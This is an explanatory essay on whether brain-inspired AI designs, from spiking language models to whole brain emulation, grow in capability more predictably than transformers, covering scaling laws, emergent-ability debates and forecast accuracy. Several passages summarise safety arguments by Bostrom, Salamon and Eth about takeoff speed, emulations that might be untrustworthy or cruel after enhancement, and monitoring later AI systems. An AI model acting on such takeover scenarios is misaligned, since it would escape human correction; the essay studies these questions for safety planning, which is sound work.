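# Is the capability growth of brain-inspired AI more predictable than that of other designs?

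## The claim and the kinds of system it compares

Brain-inspired artificial intelligence covers AI designs that take their structure, units or way of learning from neuroscience. They range from networks that borrow a single feature of nerve cells to whole brain emulation, a still hypothetical computer model of one person's brain. The opposite is de novo design, in which engineers build or train a system without copying a brain. The main example today is the transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since about 2010, several writers on the risks of AI have argued that a machine modelled on the brain would be more predictable than a de novo one. They reason that people have long experience of human minds, so such a machine should have abilities people recognise and should gain them at a pace people can follow.

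If this is right, it matters for planning, since a developer who knows roughly what the next system will be able to do can prepare tests and safeguards before it exists. But the claim is hard to judge as it stands, because it covers machines that have little in common and "predictable" can mean several things.

Most of the evidence on growth comes from systems that learn from data, and researchers describe that growth with a few standard quantities. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. For a transformer the usual estimate is six operations per adjustable weight per token of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a model with a billion weights that trains on 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Loss is the error of the model's predictions. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss over a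 text of $T$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats; at one tenth the loss would be 2.30.

Capability is what a model can do on a task, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers or fixing a faulty program. It is only loosely related to loss. Loss is an average over all the text, and four-digit multiplication is a tiny part of that text, so loss could fall smoothly while the model remained unable to multiply for a long time and then learned quickly.

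### What each design takes from the brain

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the least brain-like of the designs compared here, but it is also a neural network. Each unit multiplies incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. This simplified model of a nerve cell dates from the 1940s. The transformer's characteristic operation, attention, lets the calculation at each position in a text draw on all the earlier positions, giving more weight to some than to others. Training uses backpropagation, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The training program then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The transformer takes from the brain the idea of many simple units that learn through changes in their connections, but it leaves out pulses, most of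 the variety of cell types, brain chemistry and the brain's layout.

A neuromorphic chip copies the brain in hardware. Ordinary processors keep memory and arithmetic apart and shuttle numbers between them. A neuromorphic chip, such as Intel's Loihi, puts many small neuron-like circuits next to their own memory, and a circuit does most of its work only when a pulse reaches it. The attraction is low energy use. The chip leaves open which network runs on it and how that network learned, and a given network should return much the same answers on either kind of hardware. So a chip can change how much training a budget buys, but it has little bearing on what a network of a given size and training will be able to do. (Confusingly, writers on AI risk also call an AI "neuromorphic" when it borrows principles of the brain without copying a particular one, whatever hardware it runs on.)

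Spiking neural networks move the imitation into the units themselves. Where a transformer's units pass on continuous numbers, a spiking unit sends a brief all-or-nothing pulse or stays silent. In the common "leaky integrate-and-fire" version each unit keeps a running total $V$, which partly drains away at every step and grows with incoming pulses:

$$V_{t+1} = \lambda V_t + \sum_i w_i s_{i,t}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

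Here $s_{i,t}$ is 1 if neighbour $i$ fired at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the strength of the connection. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the unit fires and its total resets. This captures the timing and pulses of real neurons but leaves out their chemistry and branching shape. The rest of the network can stay close to ordinary AI. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) describes SpikeGPT, a language model that turns its internal signals into spikes to run efficiently on neuromorphic chips. Its backbone is RWKV, a de novo design that replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. Other researchers convert a large language model to spikes after ordinary training. A converted model provides little evidence about whether the capabilities of spiking designs grow predictably, because it acquired its abilities before the conversion.

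A brain-inspired learning rule updates a network's weights differently from backpropagation, which carries error signals backwards through the network using the exact weights of the forward connections. Neuroscientists doubt that real synapses can do this. Brain-inspired rules rely on information available at the connection itself. The oldest is Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection strengthens when the cells on both sides of it are active together. Its simplest form is $\Delta w = \eta\, x y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two cells' activities and $\eta$ is a small constant. Such a rule imitates plasticity, the changes in neurons and connections by which a brain learns, but it can be applied to a network with an artificial architecture, such as a transformer.

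Connectome-based models borrow from the nervous system of a specific animal. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Biologists finished the first one, for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, in the 1980s. The map gives a modeller the wiring but leaves out a lot that the modeller has to supply, including how strong each connection is and how each cell responds to input. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats connectomics as only one of three parts of the field, alongside neural dynamics (recording what living neurons do) and computational neuroscience (building the simulation). Many connectome models also hold the connection strengths fixed, which leaves out learning.

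Whole brain emulation would add all of this for a single brain. Anders Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, defines it as one-to-one modelling of the function of the entire brain. A machine scans the brain, and software decodes the circuitry to produce a runnable simulation with a real or virtual body. Researchers disagree about how much detail "one-to-one" requires. Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and at synapses, and points to some 200 less common signalling chemicals on top of about ten common ones. In a 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed slicing and scanning dead tissue, supplemented by laboratory experiments on neurons, but Eth doubts this will ever be enough. The level of detail matters to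 the claim because an emulation that leaves out something important may still work without being the person whose brain it came from. Bostrom, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, expected a cruder emulation with a "distorted human-ish mind" to come before a faithful one.

Brain-like AGI, a term used by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, does not fit neatly at either end. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of what human intelligence can. A brain-like AGI would use learning algorithms similar to the brain's without copying anybody's brain. It would not have any existing person's memories or personality and would have to learn what it knows from its own training and experience.

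The sequence from transformer to emulation therefore measures closeness to the brain only roughly, because designs can resemble the brain in different respects. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the task a brain solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the algorithm. An emulation is meant to reproduce the algorithm by copying the machinery, while brain-like AGI copies the algorithm without the machinery. A neuromorphic chip copies a little of the machinery and none of the algorithm. By these criteria, a spiking language model, which learns from human text to predict the next token, is more similar to a transformer than to a simulated worm. The division between brain-inspired and de novo designs is one of degree, and evidence about one design applies to another only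 to the extent that they share the features that produced the result.

### Where the claim comes from

Early versions of the claim concerned emulation and focused more on safety than on forecasting. In 2011 Anna Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported that the vast majority of participants in an informal workshop poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, thought emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. The abstract gives three mechanisms. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would make it easier to monitor later, less humanlike systems. They would also supply more researcher thinking per unit of computing power, which favours theory over brute force. The other mechanism, and the only one that concerns predictability, is that existing knowledge of human psychology would apply to emulations, so people could choose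 good candidates for copying and design suitable institutions in advance.

That claim concerns character and behaviour, not how an emulation's abilities would grow. The same limit applies to Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with Carl Shulman. Salamon, one of the claim's earliest advocates, describes emulations as "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs", but confines that familiarity to unaltered brains. The talk compares the brain to spaghetti code, badly suited to piecemeal improvement, and warns that brains could quickly become inhuman once somebody starts editing them.

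*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon, applied the word "predictable" to the date emulation arrives, not to the growth of its capabilities. It argued that emulation might come from scaling up existing technology, such as microscopy and large simulations of cortex. Emulation would then be largely an engineering problem, and its arrival would be easier to predict than that of other kinds of AI. The argument supports a latest date better than an earliest one. Steady progress in microscopy might show the date by which emulation should be possible without new inventions, but an unexpected invention could still bring it forward.

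Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas together. Chapter 14 discusses whether to promote emulation research as a safer path than AI, and Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 27*, set out the argument point by point. Bostrom lists three supposed advantages of emulation, all of which he doubts: people would understand its performance better, it would inherit human motives, and it would lead to a slower takeoff (the rise from human-level to far greater intelligence).

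One doubt about an emulation's motives is that human values might survive only in a very faithful copy, and humans are often untrustworthy or cruel anyway. Even a well-chosen person might behave unexpectedly after becoming much more intelligent and moving into alien surroundings. Bostrom sees no clear reason why emulation should lead to a slower takeoff, though there are two possible ones. First, emulations would use computing power inefficiently, so the earliest ones would be less likely to have much spare hardware to expand into. Second, they might surpass humans only in speed and numbers, whereas an AI could combine all the available hardware into one larger intellect.

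The doubt about performance matters most for forecasting. Bostrom finds it plausible that an emulation's intellectual strengths and weaknesses would be easier to understand than an AI's, since people have abundant experience with human intelligence. That experience helps with static predictability, which means knowing what the mind can and cannot do as it stands. Dynamic predictability means knowing how the mind will respond to changes meant to make it more capable, and experience with ordinary people is little help there because nobody has ever added a billion neurons to a person's brain. An AI's makers might choose a design because it is understandable in both respects. Bostrom concludes that emulation may be more predictable than a generic AI at a comparable stage, but that it is unclear whether it would be "dynamically more predictable" than an AI built by competent, safety-conscious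 programmers.

The comparison has changed since then. Bostrom's careful programmers would understand their system because they had designed it to be understood. Transformer developers choose the architecture and the data, but training sets billions of weights whose roles the developers only partly understand. A transformer is therefore closer to Bostrom's generic AI, against which emulation fared better. But developers have enlarged transformers many times and recorded the results, so there is now evidence about their dynamic predictability, while there is none for emulations.

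The same shift affects the ranking in Eth's paper, which compares three routes to AGI: de novo, neuromorphic (here meaning that it borrows key features of the brain's architecture) and emulation. Eth agrees with Bostrom that the neuromorphic route is the least safe. A neuromorphic AGI would be messier than a de novo one and so harder to align with chosen values, and it would lack the compassion and other human safeguards that an emulation inherits. Bostrom's reasoning is partly that engineers could copy pieces of the brain into a working system without understanding why it works. Eth plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety first falls as designs get messier, then rises steeply as they become similar enough to the brain to have human values.

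The curve illustrates an argument and isn't based on data. But if predictability has a similar shape, the general claim fails in the middle of the range, where a design is too unlike a human mind for psychology to apply and too complicated for its engineers to follow. The left-hand end of the curve looks more doubtful today, because it assumes an orderly de novo system, and a trained transformer is not very orderly.

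Eth is more confident than Bostrom about emulation itself. Eth argues that psychology and psychiatry could help screen emulations for antisocial tendencies, and that the brain's tangled structure should limit how fast anyone could improve an emulation. Eth concludes that takeoff from emulation would probably be much slower. Even if that is right, slower growth is not necessarily more predictable, because a slow process can be erratic and a fast one can be regular enough to forecast.

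Researchers still make this claim. Mineault and colleagues write that studying the brain could lead to "familiar human-like intelligence, which we have experience dealing with". They propose reproducing only selected properties, such as robust perception and cooperation, and note that a naive replica would reproduce human bias and aggression, and that even genetically identical twins can lead very different lives. This selective approach may well be sensible for safety, but it weakens the appeal to familiarity in forecasting, since people have no more experience of a mind with only some human properties than of a transformer.

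### Four statements that could be false

Under the single word "predictable", then, these writers have made or implied several different claims. Four statements cover the ground, each with the transformer as the standard of comparison:

1. As a brain-inspired system grows, its loss falls more regularly than a transformer's.
2. Its abilities on tasks show fewer sudden jumps.
3. Knowledge of human psychology tells a forecaster which abilities to expect from it.
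4. The technology arrives with more warning.

None of these statements implies the others. A spiking network could have a smooth loss curve and still acquire arithmetic suddenly. An emulation could appear suddenly after years of failed prototypes and still have exactly the abilities of the person it was copied from. In Bostrom's terms, the statements about loss and jumps concern dynamic predictability. The statement about psychology mostly concerns static predictability, and becomes dynamic only if human development also shows the order in which a growing system will gain its abilities. The statement about warning fits neither category, because it concerns a research field's progress before the system exists.

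The statement about loss applies only to designs that people can train at many sizes on the same data, including spiking language models and networks with brain-inspired learning rules. Researchers can fit a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to size, data or compute, to these designs as well as to transformers. The test is whether the spiking formula predicts larger models more accurately than the transformer formula does. Nobody could have made this comparison properly until recently. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* reports no known earlier work on how best to divide compute between model size and data when training such models from scratch. The statement doesn't apply to a neuromorphic chip, which has no loss of its own. It barely has a meaning for an emulation, because the brain determines the model's size and there is no agreed way to make the model ten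 times larger.

Jumps in ability can be tested in a wider range of systems, because the only requirement is that the system performs tasks. In principle, that includes simulated nervous systems of different animals. But going from a simulated worm to a simulated fly changes the species, the wiring and the body as well as the number of neurons, so a jump in ability between them would be a different kind of event from a jump between two sizes of one language model.

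Psychology should help most with a faithful emulation of a known person, and somewhat with brain-like AGI, which would learn the way the brain does but would not have lived a human life. The case is weak for spiking language models, because whatever is humanlike in their output may come from the human text they train on, and transformers train on the same kind of text. Evidence for the statement would have to show that the models' resemblance to humans comes from their design.

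The question of how much warning we would get applies to whole technologies, chiefly emulation and brain-like AGI. Bostrom thought emulation was more likely to give advance warning, because outsiders can watch the scanning facilities, image-processing software and long modelling work it needs. But Salamon said in a talk that the main inputs to emulation, which are hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, also speed up brain-like AI, which Byrnes has argued could arrive abruptly. An observer who saw all three advancing would know that something was coming but could not be sure which of the two it was.

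## How to measure whether capability growth is predictable

Capability growth is predictable to the extent that results can be forecast before anyone has them. The obvious way to test the statements about loss and sudden jumps is to plot a system's performance against its size or compute and check for a smooth curve. A smooth curve can mislead, however, because it only describes existing results.

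A smooth curve can be hard to forecast. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 training runs on small transformers of 4 to 34 million weights. The fitted curves nearly coincided over those sizes but spread far apart beyond them. A scaling law usually includes a floor, a loss that no amount of compute can get below, and small models' losses are too far above the floor to show where it lies.

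A jump in capability can, however, be easy to forecast if its threshold is known. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, which depends on the problem's difficulty. Anyone who knows this minimum can predict that models with fewer layers will fail, although models with enough layers may still not learn the task.

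### Measures of predictability

The basic measure is out-of-sample forecast error. A researcher fits a formula to small runs, uses it to predict a larger run that played no part in the fit, and compares the prediction with the result. A common formula, with $C$ for compute, is

$$\hat L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the floor and $A$ and $\alpha$ determine how far above it the loss starts and how fast it falls. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a clean example, for models of particle physics data. The formula came from runs of at most 3 × 10^18 operations. Five models trained afterwards, with up to 113 times as much compute, all came within 0.66% of their predicted loss, and the average error was 0.26%.

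Percentage errors like these can make a forecast look more accurate than it is, because much of the loss may be a floor that more training can't remove. If a model's loss is 2.0 nats and the floor is 1.7, an error of 1% is 0.02 nats, which is about 7% of the 0.3 nats that more training could remove. The error also depends on the forecaster's formula, not only on the architecture. *Skaling* (2026) compares several formulas fitted to the same low-compute runs and tested on the same 112 high-compute runs. Its new formula had an average error of 0.60%. The error of the widely used Chinchilla formula, which adds separate terms for model size and data, was almost four times as large.

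Forecasts should also come with intervals that have the right coverage, so that about nine in ten outcomes fall inside 90% intervals. Width matters too, since an interval from 0 to 100% would contain every test score. Many researchers get their intervals by refitting the formula to random resamples of their runs. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that these intervals are too narrow, because they allow for uncertainty about the curve but not for the scatter of a new run around it. It instead fits the formula to the smaller runs, predicts the held-out larger runs, and uses the spread of the errors as the range for the next prediction. This works only if the held-out runs lie in the direction of the extrapolation. For benchmark scores, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 95% intervals that contained nearly all the observed results. Most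 were narrow, but those for two hard reasoning tests, GPQA and MuSR, were wider, so predictability can differ by task even within one architecture.

Variation between training runs limits how accurate any forecast can be. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds still differ, because the seed determines the initial weights and often the order of the data. If ten runs at one model size score anywhere from 20% to 80%, no formula based only on size can accurately predict the score of a single run.

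The remaining measure is lead time, or how far ahead the forecast is made, which can be measured in compute. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when an ability would appear using only models that lacked it. They gave these models a little extra training on the task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. The more examples they used, the weaker the models in which it appeared. By extrapolating back to almost no examples, they predicted the loss at which models without the extra training would gain the ability. On four benchmarks, the predictions were within 0.1 nats of the actual loss, and in some cases they held for models trained with up to four times the compute of the models used to make them.

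The lead time a warning sign gives should be scored separately from how well it ranks training runs by when they gain an ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports an experiment on 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. Each one abruptly learned to continue sequences it had seen earlier in the text, somewhere between step 5,650 and step 7,400. Howe compared two warning signs: the formation of an internal circuit that the ability depends on, and the training loss falling below a set level. Both ranked the runs equally well, with a correlation of 0.977 between the time of the warning and the time of the jump. But the circuit gave a median of 975 steps of warning, while the loss gave only 50, and by then the jump was already under way.

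A forecaster could also get a long lead time by raising the alarm constantly, so the score must penalise false alarms. When Howe designed an artificial language in which the circuit was useful for another purpose, the circuit set off the alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not form. Requiring a behavioural sign as well as the circuit removed the false alarms. These are tiny models, and the method works only for abilities whose precursors researchers already know.

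Of these measures, lead time is the only one that carries over easily to whole brain emulation, where it would be counted in years.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about sudden jumps in language models is largely about measurement. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper lists dozens of cases. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than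 guessing, while some with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

Even a model's developers can misjudge a flat performance curve. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

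Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that researchers often create such jumps by the way they score the answers. Exact-match scoring gives credit only when every token of an answer is right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability $p^n$. For an answer of 30 tokens this gives:

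| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even sharper, because with 100 questions the model in the top row would most likely score zero and appear to have no ability.

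Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers instead of requiring an exact match, the jump became a gradual improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores: exact match, and picking the right option in a multiple-choice question.

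Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six tasks, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. The reply did not deny that real jumps can happen.

The reply explains a jump after it has happened. Forecasting one still requires predicting $p$ for the larger model, and the exact-match score is very sensitive to $p$. A forecast of 0.95 gives a score of 21%, but the score will be 16% if $p$ turns out to be 0.94 and 29% if it turns out to be 0.96. A gentler score doesn't help someone who needs the whole answer to be right, such as a developer who wants to know whether a model can write a working program.

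Continuous scores don't always make capability growth predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When the researchers compared the right answer with the other listed options, as a multiple-choice score must, the correlation was that high for only about 40% of questions. This is because the score depends on how much probability the model gives to particular wrong answers, which fluctuates as models grow. The Brier score, a continuous score that measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, did not restore predictability.

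Some jumps remain even when researchers use continuous scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data and plotted their results against loss instead of size. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models performed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. On MMLU, the turning point remained when the researchers used continuous scores. A developer who can forecast loss could use such a threshold to forecast the jump, but only after someone has found the threshold, which these researchers did by training models past it.

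Lourie and colleagues cite other work to argue that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities at the same loss, even if their architectures differ. They checked this on two versions of the transformer, and the results followed a common trend. If this also holds for spiking language models, they should acquire their abilities at the same losses as transformers trained on the same text, and any jumps in ability would depend more on the text and tasks than on the design. But two transformers are much more alike than a transformer and a spiking network, so the claim still needs to be tested on spiking models.

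### Runs that split into successes and failures

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each size to do addition, using a different seed for each. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit ones. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some runs generalising well to the longer numbers and others failing. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, apart from an abrupt start at the smallest size that could learn the task. A study with one run per size would therefore show a jump or a smooth curve depending on the seeds. The two groups remained under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the split.

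Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, randomised the last layers 80 times and trained each version further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the mix was MMLU questions, the versions with half a billion weights split into two groups by MMLU score, while those with 1.5 billion all reached roughly chance level or better. Their training loss showed no such split. The experiment only partly imitates training from scratch, but it shows that loss can be regular even when abilities are irregular.

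*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar variation in Pythia, a set of openly available models with ten fully trained seeds at each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to complete a simple repeated sequence. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million did learn to, but at different points in training. The researchers then took a model's attention patterns from just after its jump in ability and copied them into the same model from just before the jump. This recovered most of the ability, which suggests that learning those patterns was the bottleneck. The explanation is specific to attention, so a design without attention might have fewer jumps, or have them in other places.

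Near a threshold, a forecast of an ability should be a probability, such as a 70% chance that a model of a given size will learn to add long numbers. Checking whether about seven in ten such forecasts come true requires many tasks or many runs, because a single large run can't show whether 70% was right.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

A comparison between a brain-inspired architecture and a transformer should use the same training data, compute budgets and range of model sizes for both. It should also use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because loss per token depends on token length. If the tokenizers have to differ, researchers can convert loss to bits per character. For spiking networks, researchers also have to say how they count compute, since silent units save work on a neuromorphic chip but may save none on an ordinary processor.

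How predictable an architecture looks also depends on how thoroughly it was tuned, which is easier to overlook. Every training run depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Lourie and colleagues found that when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible in their small transformers. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. So an architecture can look erratic only because it was lightly tuned. This probably puts new designs at a disadvantage, because researchers have been finding good settings for transformers since 2017.

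Small models are also the hardest to tune. The share of combinations of settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million. But small runs take little compute. The same researchers estimate that one run with a billion weights uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Even careful work can leave a comparison between designs unsettled. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that rescale their internal signals before each processing step ("pre-norm") with others that do so afterwards ("post-norm"). Pre-norm did better at the sizes they trained. Post-norm eventually overtook it in extrapolations that gave each design its own floor, but not in those that assumed a common floor. They preferred pre-norm, partly because of its lead at the trained sizes and partly because post-norm had been harder to tune throughout. If extrapolation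 has this much trouble separating two kinds of transformer, comparing a spiking network with a transformer will require large runs that check the forecasts directly.

Each size needs several seeds, with the same number for both designs. The researchers should register their forecasts before the large run starts, including the formula, the scoring rule and what will count as a jump. Otherwise they can choose whichever formula happens to fit. One of Howe's warning signs appeared to give 34,200 steps of notice in an early experiment, but it failed a pre-registered check. It raised false alarms on new runs, and it had mostly been detecting changes the experimenter had made to the training.

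The registration should cover the training recipe too. Howe's rule that the warning comes a fixed 975 steps before the jump passed two blind tests, one on a wider model and one on a new artificial language. Halving the learning rate then made the gap 2.27 times as long. A new rule, that the warning comes about 84% of the way to the jump, passed another blind test.

### Why a short record looks smooth

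Any gently bending curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so an architecture with results from only a narrow range of compute will nearly always seem regular. Consider two invented formulas, with compute measured in multiples of the smallest run:

$$L_1 = 1.7 + 1.3\,C^{-0.1}, \qquad L_2 = 3.0\,C^{-0.0405}.$$

Between $C = 1$ and $C = 10$, the two formulas are never more than about 0.005 nats apart, which could easily be less than the difference between two runs with different seeds. At $C = 10{,}000$, the first gives a loss of 2.22 and the second 2.07. Someone who had trained only the small models could fit either formula almost perfectly and be unable to tell which was right.

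Forecasts become less certain the further they reach beyond the pilot runs, even when the form of the curve is known. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that the effect of an error in the exponent $\alpha$ grows in proportion to the logarithm of that distance. An error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the predicted loss above the floor by about 5% at 100 times the compute of the pilot runs and by about 9% at 10,000 times. A forecast that is accurate to within 1% is therefore much more impressive at 100 times the pilot compute than at three times.

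Short records also hide jumps. If OpenAI had stopped at 10^21 operations, GPT-3's arithmetic scores would have formed a flat line near zero. An architecture that nobody has trained at large scale has had little chance to surprise anyone, so a lack of surprises should not count in its favour. A fair comparison with transformers would first check how smooth the transformer record looks when cut down to the same range of compute and the same number of runs.

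## How well the growth of transformer models has been forecast

The transformer has a much longer record of forecasts than any brain-inspired design, and most of them start from one formula for a model's loss:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

$N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $E$ is the floor, which exists because most sentences could continue in more than one way. $A/N^a$ is the extra loss from having too few weights, and $B/D^b$ is the extra loss from having too little text. $A$ and $B$ set the size of the two extra losses, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

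Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised this version in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022). They estimated $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.993 nats. Most of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of text. The team then used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or 1.937 nats. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on most tests.

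Extrapolation depends heavily on the floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports forecasts for large Pythia models based on smaller ones. A formula without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-weight model.

### How two teams divided the same compute

The formula also shows how to divide a compute budget between size and text. Training takes about $C = 6ND$ operations, so a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where a small shift in either direction gains nothing, which gives

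$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\,b/(a+b)}, \qquad D_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\,a/(a+b)}.$$

If the two exponents are equal, size and text should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann found roughly this, recommending about 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as many tokens for ten times the compute. Two years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, had recommended about 5.4 times as many weights and only 1.9 times as many tokens for the same increase in compute. Developers followed this advice for a while, and Lourie and colleagues note that several early language models had too little training as a result.

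Both teams had smooth curves, and later researchers traced the disagreement to details of method. These included how long the learning rate took to warm up, whether the team retuned the learning rate at each size, and whether the count of weights included the embedding, a table that converts tokens into numbers. The embedding makes up a larger share of the weights in small models than in large ones, so leaving it out changes how fast size appears to grow. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the discrepancy in two-layer transformers by counting the weights with and without the embedding.

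Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting a model's weights, and all six gave a reasonable scaling law for loss. So a formula can forecast loss fairly well and still give poor advice on how to build the next model. This limits what we can conclude from a regular loss curve, because the curve describes models trained in a particular way, which may not be the best way.

### What the GPT-4 team predicted

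OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of a large model's loss. The team fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained by the same method, each using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any of its partial results. GPT-4's final loss, which they measured on internal code kept out of the training data, was very close to the prediction.

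They also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models with at most one thousandth of the compute. They worked with the logarithm of the pass rate $p$ and averaged it over the problems:

$$-\operatorname{mean}\left[\ln p(C)\right] = \alpha\, C^{-k}.$$

The team excluded the 15 hardest problems because small models almost never solve them, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from. They sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions worked well for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The report also describes a task, called hindsight neglect, where extrapolation would have failed. The task requires a model to judge a bet by its odds and ignore how it turned out. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

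These are impressive results over a very long extrapolation, especially for loss. But OpenAI published them after the fact and chose which ones to show, and the coding forecast left out the problems for which advance warning would have been most useful. To match this record, a brain-inspired design would need accurate loss forecasts at 10,000 times the compute of the pilot runs, and fairly accurate forecasts for some tasks at 1,000 times.

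### From loss to tasks

Performance across tasks in general has proved much harder to forecast than the coding example suggests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good predictions. They checked whether the score on each task followed a simple curve as loss fell, one that becomes a straight line after a standard transformation. Scores did so on only 18 tasks (39%). On some of the others, scores fell as loss improved, or rose and then fell. The remaining tasks had very noisy scores, no trend, or a sudden jump of the kind debated as an emergent ability.

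The 39% figure may not hold even for other transformers. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten of the tasks with results from a second research group and found three whose trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different architectures, question formats and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the first group's models covered a wide enough range of losses to show a trend, but the second group's did not.

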